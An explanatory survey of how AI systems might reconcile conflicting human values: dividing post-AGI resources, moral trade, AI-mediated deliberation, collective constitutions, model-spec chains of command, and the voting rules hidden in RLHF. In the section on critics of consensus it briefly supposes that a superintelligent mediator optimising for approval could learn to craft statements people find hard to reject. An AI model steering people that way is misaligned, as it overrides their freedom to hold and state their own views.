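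Real people may be easier to satisfy than this, since, as Drexler points out, most would care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. But Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill warn in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, that some selfish wants may never run out. People might want endless extra years of bliss, galaxies as collector's items, or bigger works of art than their rivals have. Moorhouse and MacAskill also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn, which they take as weak evidence that greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. This doesn't count heavily against Drexler, because keeping money is different from fighting for more of it. But one powerful party with linear preferences is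 enough to start a fight, and Drexler agrees that the desire for power over others remains a problem at any level of wealth.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Suppose each has 10 units now and an even chance of ending up with either 10,000 or 1. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal division would give each 5,000. They would have to agree early, because a country whose chance of winning rose above about 92% would prefer to gamble and would be tempted to break any agreement it had already signed.

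A division of the future might not last. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for part of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. To prevent a repeat, Forethought suggests letting people commit only a limited share of their future resources early on, perhaps 10%.

### When people care about every share

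Both parties in the table care only about what they own. Suppose instead that one is a rancher and the other is an animal advocate, who dislikes each unit used for cruel farming as much as she values a unit of her own. Today her unit and the rancher's cancel out, so the world is worth 0 to her. If the stock grows a millionfold and each takes half, the world is still worth 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0 to her. She gains nothing from the growth, because what she objects to grows as fast as what she wants.

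No division can end this conflict while the rancher uses his share as he likes, but the two could make a deal about how he uses it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both admire.

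The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other side does. Rebecca would then think the two campaign donations were worth a net $500 to her cause. She would still gain from the deal if she thought a dollar for Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

Similarly, the rancher might switch to painless methods in return for a tenth of the advocate's share. The advocate would keep 900,000 units and the suffering would stop, so the expansion would be worth 900,000 to her instead of nothing.

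Ord thinks that lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to such deals. The advocate has to know that the rancher is keeping his promise, and also that he wouldn't have changed his methods anyway. Inspections and deposits can help with the promise, but it is very hard to check what someone would have done without a deal. A superintelligence that could predict people's behaviour might be able to. Payments could also encourage bad behaviour. For example, someone with no interest in ranching might take it up in the hope that the advocate would pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop offering deals that clearly do more harm than good.

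### Partial agreement plus trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral trade is the most likely route to a very good future. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a world far better than ours could fall well short. The world could also reach that range if nearly everyone came to the right moral view and acted on it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this unlikely.

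People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, their deeper aims may diverge. Somebody who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would look almost worthless to somebody who values the satisfaction of many different desires. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Objective moral truths, if there are any, may be so strange that people won't want to act on them, and if there are none, people have little reason to end up with precisely the same values.

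Trade requires much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases where as few as one person in a million holds the right view and wants to act on it. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. The parties could also use the same resources to serve both their aims, for example by creating a society whose members are both blissful and wise. AI delegates could search for such deals with almost no effort, and superintelligence might make contracts impossible to break.

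Arguments like these persuaded MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. His estimate is still pessimistic partly because trade works badly between parties who value all resources linearly and want to use them in different ways. Two worshippers of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because they can't dedicate the same temple exclusively to each god. If two linear parties have equal holdings, even a perfect deal can at most double what each has, from half the value of all the resources to the full value.

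### Pooling shares for a common purpose

A later article, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, finds much larger gains when many people share a goal that each cares about only slightly. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. A galaxy devoted to the shared goal is worth 1 to each of them, while a galaxy used for private purposes is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. Each person gets 1,000 if they all use their galaxies privately, but a million if they all devote them to the shared goal.

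But a person who kept their own galaxy while everyone else contributed would get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so everyone has a reason to let others contribute instead. For this reason, Yampolskiy's universes, or any plan that gives people complete control of their shares, would probably leave shared goals underfunded. Researchers at Forethought hoped voluntary contracts would solve the problem but found it surprisingly hard to avoid. They favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goals they vote for.

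The gains depend on people contributing more when a shared goal becomes cheaper to achieve. People today seem to give charities a fairly fixed share of their income however much good a dollar does. If that habit lasts, pooling won't increase what they contribute. People may also pool their resources for a narrower goal than benefiting humanity. A nationalist who values her country's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would gain more by joining a billion compatriots than by joining all ten billion people in Forethought's example.

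### Threats and extortion

The techniques that make deals easier could also help people make threats. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does. She could commit to mistreating vast numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If Bob agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Unlike the fanatics in Cederborg's examples, Alice has no wish to hurt anyone, and she would have left the animals alone if Bob hadn't cared about them.

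If people carried out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh all the gains from trade. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, considers a future in which carrying out threats takes up 1% of all resources. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, that future is worth 98% of what it could have been (99 − 1). If they count 100 times as much, it is worth −1% (99 − 100), which is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, considerate people may lose most of their resources, because they give in to threats but don't make any themselves.

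A superintelligence that enforced the division could forbid threats, but it would first have to recognise them. Alice and the rancher might both offer to spare animals in return for payment. The rancher's offer is a trade because he would have farmed the animals anyway, while Alice's is extortion because she wouldn't have touched them. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each would have done if the other party had never been willing to pay, which is the same difficulty Ord found with trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that existing laws against blackmail allow some destructive threats, and they aren't sure everyone would accept a stricter system.

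Another idea is to redirect threats. Bob could build an AI system that cares slightly more about preventing some harmless event, such as somebody making a particular sphere, than about protecting the animals. Alice would then do better to threaten to make the sphere, and no animals would suffer if she carried out the threat. But *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) acknowledges that Bob might still hand over resources to stop her. The method limits the damage from threats without making extortion less profitable.

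DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, places this in a wider class of changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. These changes needn't shift power between the parties, and the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. But DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might make binding commitments that rule these changes out before anyone adopts them.

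### What could block trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill name other obstacles. If only a few people hold power, the right moral view may not be represented, so nobody could trade on its behalf. The timing of a deal also matters, because people who still lack ordinary comforts might give up distant galaxies to get those comforts, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies as well.

A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop Max, because an authority able to forbid his city could forbid much else. Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements suggests limiting how people use their resources, to prevent weapons and whatever others regard as major wrongs. If the rule covered everything that anyone regarded as a major wrong, people would have very little freedom in how they used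 their shares. A rule that covered only the deliberate creation of suffering would stop Max and leave most disagreements to be settled by trade.

Dividing power as well as resources has its own risks. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about the same paper, a reader called OscarD worries that separate powers might go to war, threaten each other, or waste resources racing to claim space. OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and align it to "the good". That would remove the rival powers, but the two countries would have to agree on what "the good" is, or at least on how the system should find out.

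## Reaching terms by deliberation and written principles

Two countries that can't agree on what is good might still agree to discuss it on fair terms. The bargaining and voting rules described so far mostly take people's wishes as given. In a discussion, people can also explain their reasons, change their minds and suggest new options. Supporters of deliberation therefore want an AI system to take its terms from a fair discussion among the people it affects, rather than from a formula its designers chose.

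Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the allocation system considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored urgent need. A 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The result was still a formula, but the people it affected had helped choose the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

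The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion are hard to combine. An election gives everyone an equal vote without much discussion. A citizens' assembly, in which a small random sample of the public studies an issue, offers equality and careful discussion but leaves almost everybody out. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues note that governments, companies and charities already use software to help people deliberate. They want the most powerful systems we create to act on the will of humanity.

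### Simulating a citizens' assembly

Jan Leike's *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) puts the cost of a reasonably representative assembly at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, assemblies on a million questions would cost $200 billion. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, suggested recording some real deliberations and training language models to imitate them on new questions. The plan has four steps:

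1. Hired workers pick out conversations in which a chatbot has to make a value judgement, for example on a politically sensitive topic or a grey area of a company's content policy.
2. People from varied backgrounds each write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views. They then study a question with an AI assistant, debate it, and try to reach a compromise or a decision.
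3. A language model learns to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, and the system combines their conclusions into an answer.

Leike imagines a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated assembly, whose debate the user could read or join. If the assembly disagreed with ChatGPT's answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the model's training. Leike wants real people to take part in any important decision, and describes the simulation as a cheap approximation for other decisions.

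The fourth step still needs an aggregation rule, and Leike admits that a bad one could ruin the process. The simulated people could debate until they found a compromise, but there may not always be one. They could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to neglect minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. Somebody with 100 credits could cast one vote on each of 100 issues, or ten votes on the issue they cared about most. Real voters would be tempted to trade votes illegally, but designers could stop simulated voters from doing so.

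Simulated people may also misrepresent real ones. Language models pick up stereotypes from their training data, and Leike expects them to do worse on unusual views. The most important test would be to hold real assemblies on some of the same questions and compare the decisions. That test could still miss serious errors. If the model consistently misrepresented a group that made up 2% of the population, the simulated and real assemblies would usually agree, because the group's votes would rarely change the outcome.

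Leike presents the plan as a practical step toward CEV, but the simulation would represent people's present values. If people changed their minds, researchers would have to record new deliberations, so the system could make moral progress no faster than we do. Simulated people would probably decide better if they knew more, but education tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge, and Leike doesn't know how to separate the two effects. A designer who tried would have to decide, as a designer of CEV would, which changes count as learning and which turn someone into a different person.

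### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a smaller role for AI, in which real people deliberate and the AI looks for common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would come to agree.

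In a typical session, five people each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to select the best. The members rank the statements they receive, criticise the winner in writing, and rank revised statements. The voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but like any rule based on rankings, it can't meet all of Arrow's conditions.

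The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, a sixth member acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced negotiator.

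Deliberation also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the majority and minority shares of a group, which is 60 points if 80% agree and 20% disagree. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But people did converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than the AI.

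Where members disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own opinions shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

The researchers also held an online assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them, although the evidence was weaker for the last three in the table.

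| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine had caused the shifts on other issues. But the assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine doesn't check facts, so the results don't show that people's views became better informed.

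The experiments also show little about conflicts in which somebody has to lose. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement. A, B and C might all approve a well-written paragraph about policies P, Q and R, but the system would still have to choose one of the policies. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, whereas a group that stood to lose its water supply would have good reason to refuse to agree.

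Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussions steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to speak for themselves. The objection matters more as the mediator becomes more capable. A superintelligence aiming for high approval might learn to write statements that people find hard to reject, regardless of the views they had expressed beforehand.

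### From five people to everyone

The largest groups in the experiments had five people deliberating. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement for 1,000 people might be too bland to be useful, and that nobody could easily check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions behind it. The machine might also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Their votes in the simulated election would then be partly wrong, even though the rule for counting votes treated everyone equally. The researchers suggest showing people their predicted preferences so that they can correct any errors.

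To make large deliberations easier to check, the paper proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

This could distort the result if each stage followed its majority. A view could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000, if six sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A view held by 300 people, three at each table, would disappear at the first stage. Assigning people to tables at random would make the first outcome unlikely but the second more likely. The machine would therefore have to carry minority views forward from each table, as its revised statements did in the small groups.

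Deliberation is also limited by how much attention people can give it. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves people time but brings back the risk in Leike's plan that a representative misrepresents the person it speaks for.

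### Asking the public for principles

People could agree on general principles, instead of discussing each question separately, and let a company train its model to follow them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 American adults. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

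Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose 90% of people belong to the larger group, and 95% of them support a statement that only 20% of the smaller group supports. Overall support is 87.5%, but the score is 0.19, far below the 0.723 needed for inclusion. This scoring protects a smaller group, provided the software recognises it as a group. A religious minority whose members voted like everybody else on most questions might be split between the two groups, and its objections would barely affect the score.

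The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well at mathematics and language. But its answers matched American political opinion slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

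The organisers' choices affected the result. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and rejected proposals that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report crimes. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. Early examples can influence what people propose, though Huang and colleagues doubt that these 21 mattered much among 275 statements. The larger limitation is that the method kept what both groups already liked, so it produced a good list of shared principles but left out the questions on which the groups most needed a compromise.

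For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected the ranking model, so part of the agreement may not come from the Model Spec.

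Researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. The reviewers had a reasonable case for using their own judgement, because someone who rates a single persuasive political message can't see what would happen if a million people received messages tailored to them. But this left the decision to the company, with the public only advising it. The contributors to CEV would have had less power than the company, because they could veto humanity's extrapolated wishes but not rewrite them.

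### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec contains background values and explicit rules. OpenAI gives it three goals: to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm to users and others, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. When these conflict, the model follows a chain of command. In an earlier version, which thezvi summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's platform rules come first, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, default guidelines and finally untrusted text.

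Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although operators can't turn it against users' basic interests. Other people aren't principals, but Claude is still supposed to care about their well-being. When negotiating for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. On contested political questions, it should present different views fairly and by default keep its own opinions to itself.

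These rules are sensible for an assistant because the other side in a negotiation can usually find its own representative. If a single superintelligence made decisions for everyone, the other side would have nobody else to turn to. Keeping quiet about contested values also works much better in conversation than in government, since a system that divides a water supply has to favour somebody. A chain of command settles whose instructions take priority but not whose interests are greater, and a villager who has never used the system gives it no instructions.

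Even a clear ranking leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and says different readings of it would lead to different rankings of the same answers. Much of the balancing therefore happens when the model applies the principles, after the public has discussed them.

### Recording why people want things

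In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute some of these difficulties to the way AI developers represent values. A principle written in ordinary language can be too vague to apply in a new situation. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Preferences record what people choose but not why, so someone who enjoys scrolling through social media every evening would look the same as someone who is addicted to it.

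The programme is called "full-stack" because it aims to align companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for a recommendation system, a daily user count for the company, and quarterly revenue for investors. An AI system that serves its company perfectly could therefore still fail to give the person the connection they wanted.

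One proposal is to build "thick models of value", which would store people's values in a structured form along with the reasons for them. Suppose one group wants free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on harmful speech because it cares about safety and dignity. A list of their preferences would show only that they disagree, but a record of their reasons might help identify a policy both could accept, such as one that allows open debate but restricts threats.

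The approach also requires a way to tell a real value from a passing taste, an addiction or the effect of social pressure. Edelman and colleagues compare this to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say. But the task is less neutral than the comparison suggests. A secular observer might attribute a woman's religious dress to social pressure, while she considers it part of her identity. If designers decided who was right, they would be taking a side. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical. Better information about people's reasons would help a system find compromises, but when no compromise existed, the system would still need a rule for deciding who gave way.

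### Letting minorities rule options out

People could also deliberate about which options to rule out and leave the final choice for later. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study formal rules for deciding which options a society should exclude. One rule gives minorities a limited veto. A group that makes up a fraction s of the population can block an option if none of its members find it acceptable and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it.

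With only P, Q and R available, nobody can block anything. Each group is a third of the population, so it can block an option only if it prefers more than two-thirds of the options to that one. Even a group's worst option has only two of the three above it, which is exactly two-thirds. If we add the fourth policy from earlier, which gives A 30, B 50 and C 8, each group prefers three-quarters of the options to its worst one and can block it. If every group finds its worst option unacceptable, A blocks R, B blocks P and C blocks the fourth policy, which leaves Q.

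Q is a reasonable compromise, but it wins only because somebody added an inferior policy, as with the 0-to-1 scales. If a superintelligence drew up the list of options, people would therefore need a say in which options are added as well as which are removed.

### Matching effort to the stakes

Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to in fair conditions. No society could discuss every decision a powerful AI system makes, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the system should vary its method with the situation. For a new and important problem, the system might bring people together to negotiate. It could simulate the negotiation if a real one would take too long, or work out what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way. For routine cases, it could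 apply a rule from an earlier agreement.

Levine and colleagues offer one way to formalise the choice, based on Nash's bargaining solution. The system picks the method m that maximises the expected value of

∏ Δu<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) − C(m, x<sub>m</sub>).

Here x<sub>m</sub> is the arrangement the method produces, Δu<sub>i</sub> is party i's gain compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Suppose a simple rule has C = 0 and gives two parties 3 units each, while a simulated negotiation has C = 5 and gives them 4 each. The rule scores 9 and the simulation scores 16 − 5 = 11, so the system uses the simulation. If all the gains were a tenth as large, the rule would score 0.09 and the simulation −4.84, so the system would use the rule.

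Subtracting a cost removes one of the main advantages of Nash's solution, that it needs no common unit for the parties' gains. If the simulation cost 10, the rule would score 9 and the simulation 6. Doubling the numbers on one party's scale would change the scores to 18 and 22, so the simulation would win even though nobody's preferences had changed. The designers could instead subtract the cost from the logarithm of the product. Changing a party's unit would then add the same amount to every method's score, without changing their ranking. But making all the gains a tenth as large would also change every score equally, so the system would no longer respond to the stakes. To decide when a question deserves more thought, it has to measure how much people stand to gain against the cost of thinking, which requires the comparisons Nash avoided.

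The system also has to estimate the stakes before it has studied the problem. A rule that worked in many ordinary cases might do serious harm in the next one, and a system relying on it might not detect the harm. Levine and colleagues' formula allows for uncertainty about what people want, but a system that was confidently wrong would not check.

A superintelligence could simulate people with very little effort, while consulting real people would take as long as it does now. The formula would then nearly always favour simulation, unless the designers counted being consulted as a benefit in itself. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from the decisions they lead to, and that language models shouldn't automate those parts. If that is right, people could reasonably object to a decision made without consulting them, even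 if the simulation had predicted all their answers correctly.

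## How training on human feedback handles disagreement

AI companies already consult people in a narrow way, by asking them to compare chatbot answers and training models on their choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every such training method contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developers meant to choose one. When people disagree about which answer is better, the method's mathematics determines whose view prevails.

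### How the training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. They adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

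The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that somebody prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers typically adapt a language model to output a single number, which serves as a response's score. They then train it to make the choices people made as likely as possible. The predicted chance that a person will choose one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

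The formula treats each answer as having one true quality, with people's choices varying around it by chance. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the reward model scores that answer slightly higher, but it can't represent two groups of people wanting different things.

### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, training on human feedback follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it can assign any value to each answer and has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

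The proof is short. When the fit is as good as possible, changing one answer's score slightly can't improve it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all the answers z, must equal its actual win rate:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, which doesn't affect the order. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by Ernst Zermelo.

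Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Majority contests won | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 0 | 0.2 | −1.24 |

X beats both alternatives by majority vote, but Y gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer Y to X, although 60% actually prefer X.

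Y is a defensible choice, since it is everyone's first or second preference and X is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda's rule favours widely acceptable answers, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. But Y wins only because the comparisons include Z, which nobody ranks first. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40, so Borda's rule breaks the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

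The majority could also exploit the rule by claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's Borda score to 0.4 and make X win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who compare answers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

The third step of training can make the chatbot give a slightly preferred answer almost every time. In the idealised case, this step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e<sup>kr</sup>, where r is the reward and k sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the chatbot was equally likely to give X and Y beforehand, Y becomes about 1.4 times as likely as X when k is 1, and about 20 times as likely when k is 10.

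### When paraphrases change the winner

Language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the comparisons also include three paraphrases of Y, and people are evenly divided between any two versions. Each version's Borda score is then (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58. X still scores 0.6, so it now wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer. Paraphrases then share their weight instead of each counting in full. But the developers have to decide which answers are close together, and similar wording is a poor guide. Two answers about a medicine's dose might differ by a single digit, even though one dose is safe and the other is fatal.

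Real reward models are also limited because they calculate all their scores from shared parameters, so a change that corrects one comparison may spoil others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, the best overall fit can give a lower score to the answer everyone prefers than to the alternative. The chatbot could then fail the Pareto test. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

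### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. RLHF counts each comparison equally, regardless of how much it matters to the person making it, so it trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

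Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. When β is 5, a person picks the better of two answers 99% of the time if the answers' utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any method could achieve to the average utility this one achieves.

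Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 5, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The comparisons therefore don't show which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.2 and each other answer's is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues use a similar case to prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

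(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. RLHF can do worse. When β is large, its distortion can be about twice this limit even without the penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β.

These results depend on β being the same for everybody, which puts people's utilities on a common scale. With the same β, two people who care equally about an answer would choose it equally consistently. But a tired worker, or one reading in a second language, would make more mistakes and so appear to care less.

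Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. With only one each, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the whole mix of preferences. Developers could then maximize something other than average utility, such as the product of people's utilities. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel, though it may become less reliable once they know they are being timed.

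### When majority labels hide a minority

Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example with X, Y and Z, this seemingly routine data cleaning makes X win instead of Y. The labels are the same as if the 40% had agreed with everyone else.

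A 51% majority also produces the same label as a 99% majority. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that this teaches language models to make equally decisive choices whether people agree or not. It recommends publishing each person's judgement separately.

Minority labels may often reflect a different judgment rather than a mistake, which weakens the case for discarding them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts whose annotators had highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. Annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an overlap of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 for annotators who agreed. This suggests that they had read the posts carefully but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. On disputed posts, the models tested sided with the majority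 about 70% of the time.

The majority view also depends on whom the developers hire. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses data in which crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but their judgements produced identical rankings of the six AI models, so the disagreement was not visible in the rankings.

One remedy is to learn separate rules from underrepresented groups and add them to a model trained on majority labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests this for judging which content is unsafe. The added rules can only mark more content as unsafe, so they help groups who think the majority permits too much, but not those who think it forbids too much.

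### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the single score for each answer with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Developers then train the chatbot to play a game in which each side tries to produce the answer that more people prefer. At equilibrium, no rival chatbot could produce answers that people prefer to the trained chatbot's more than half the time.

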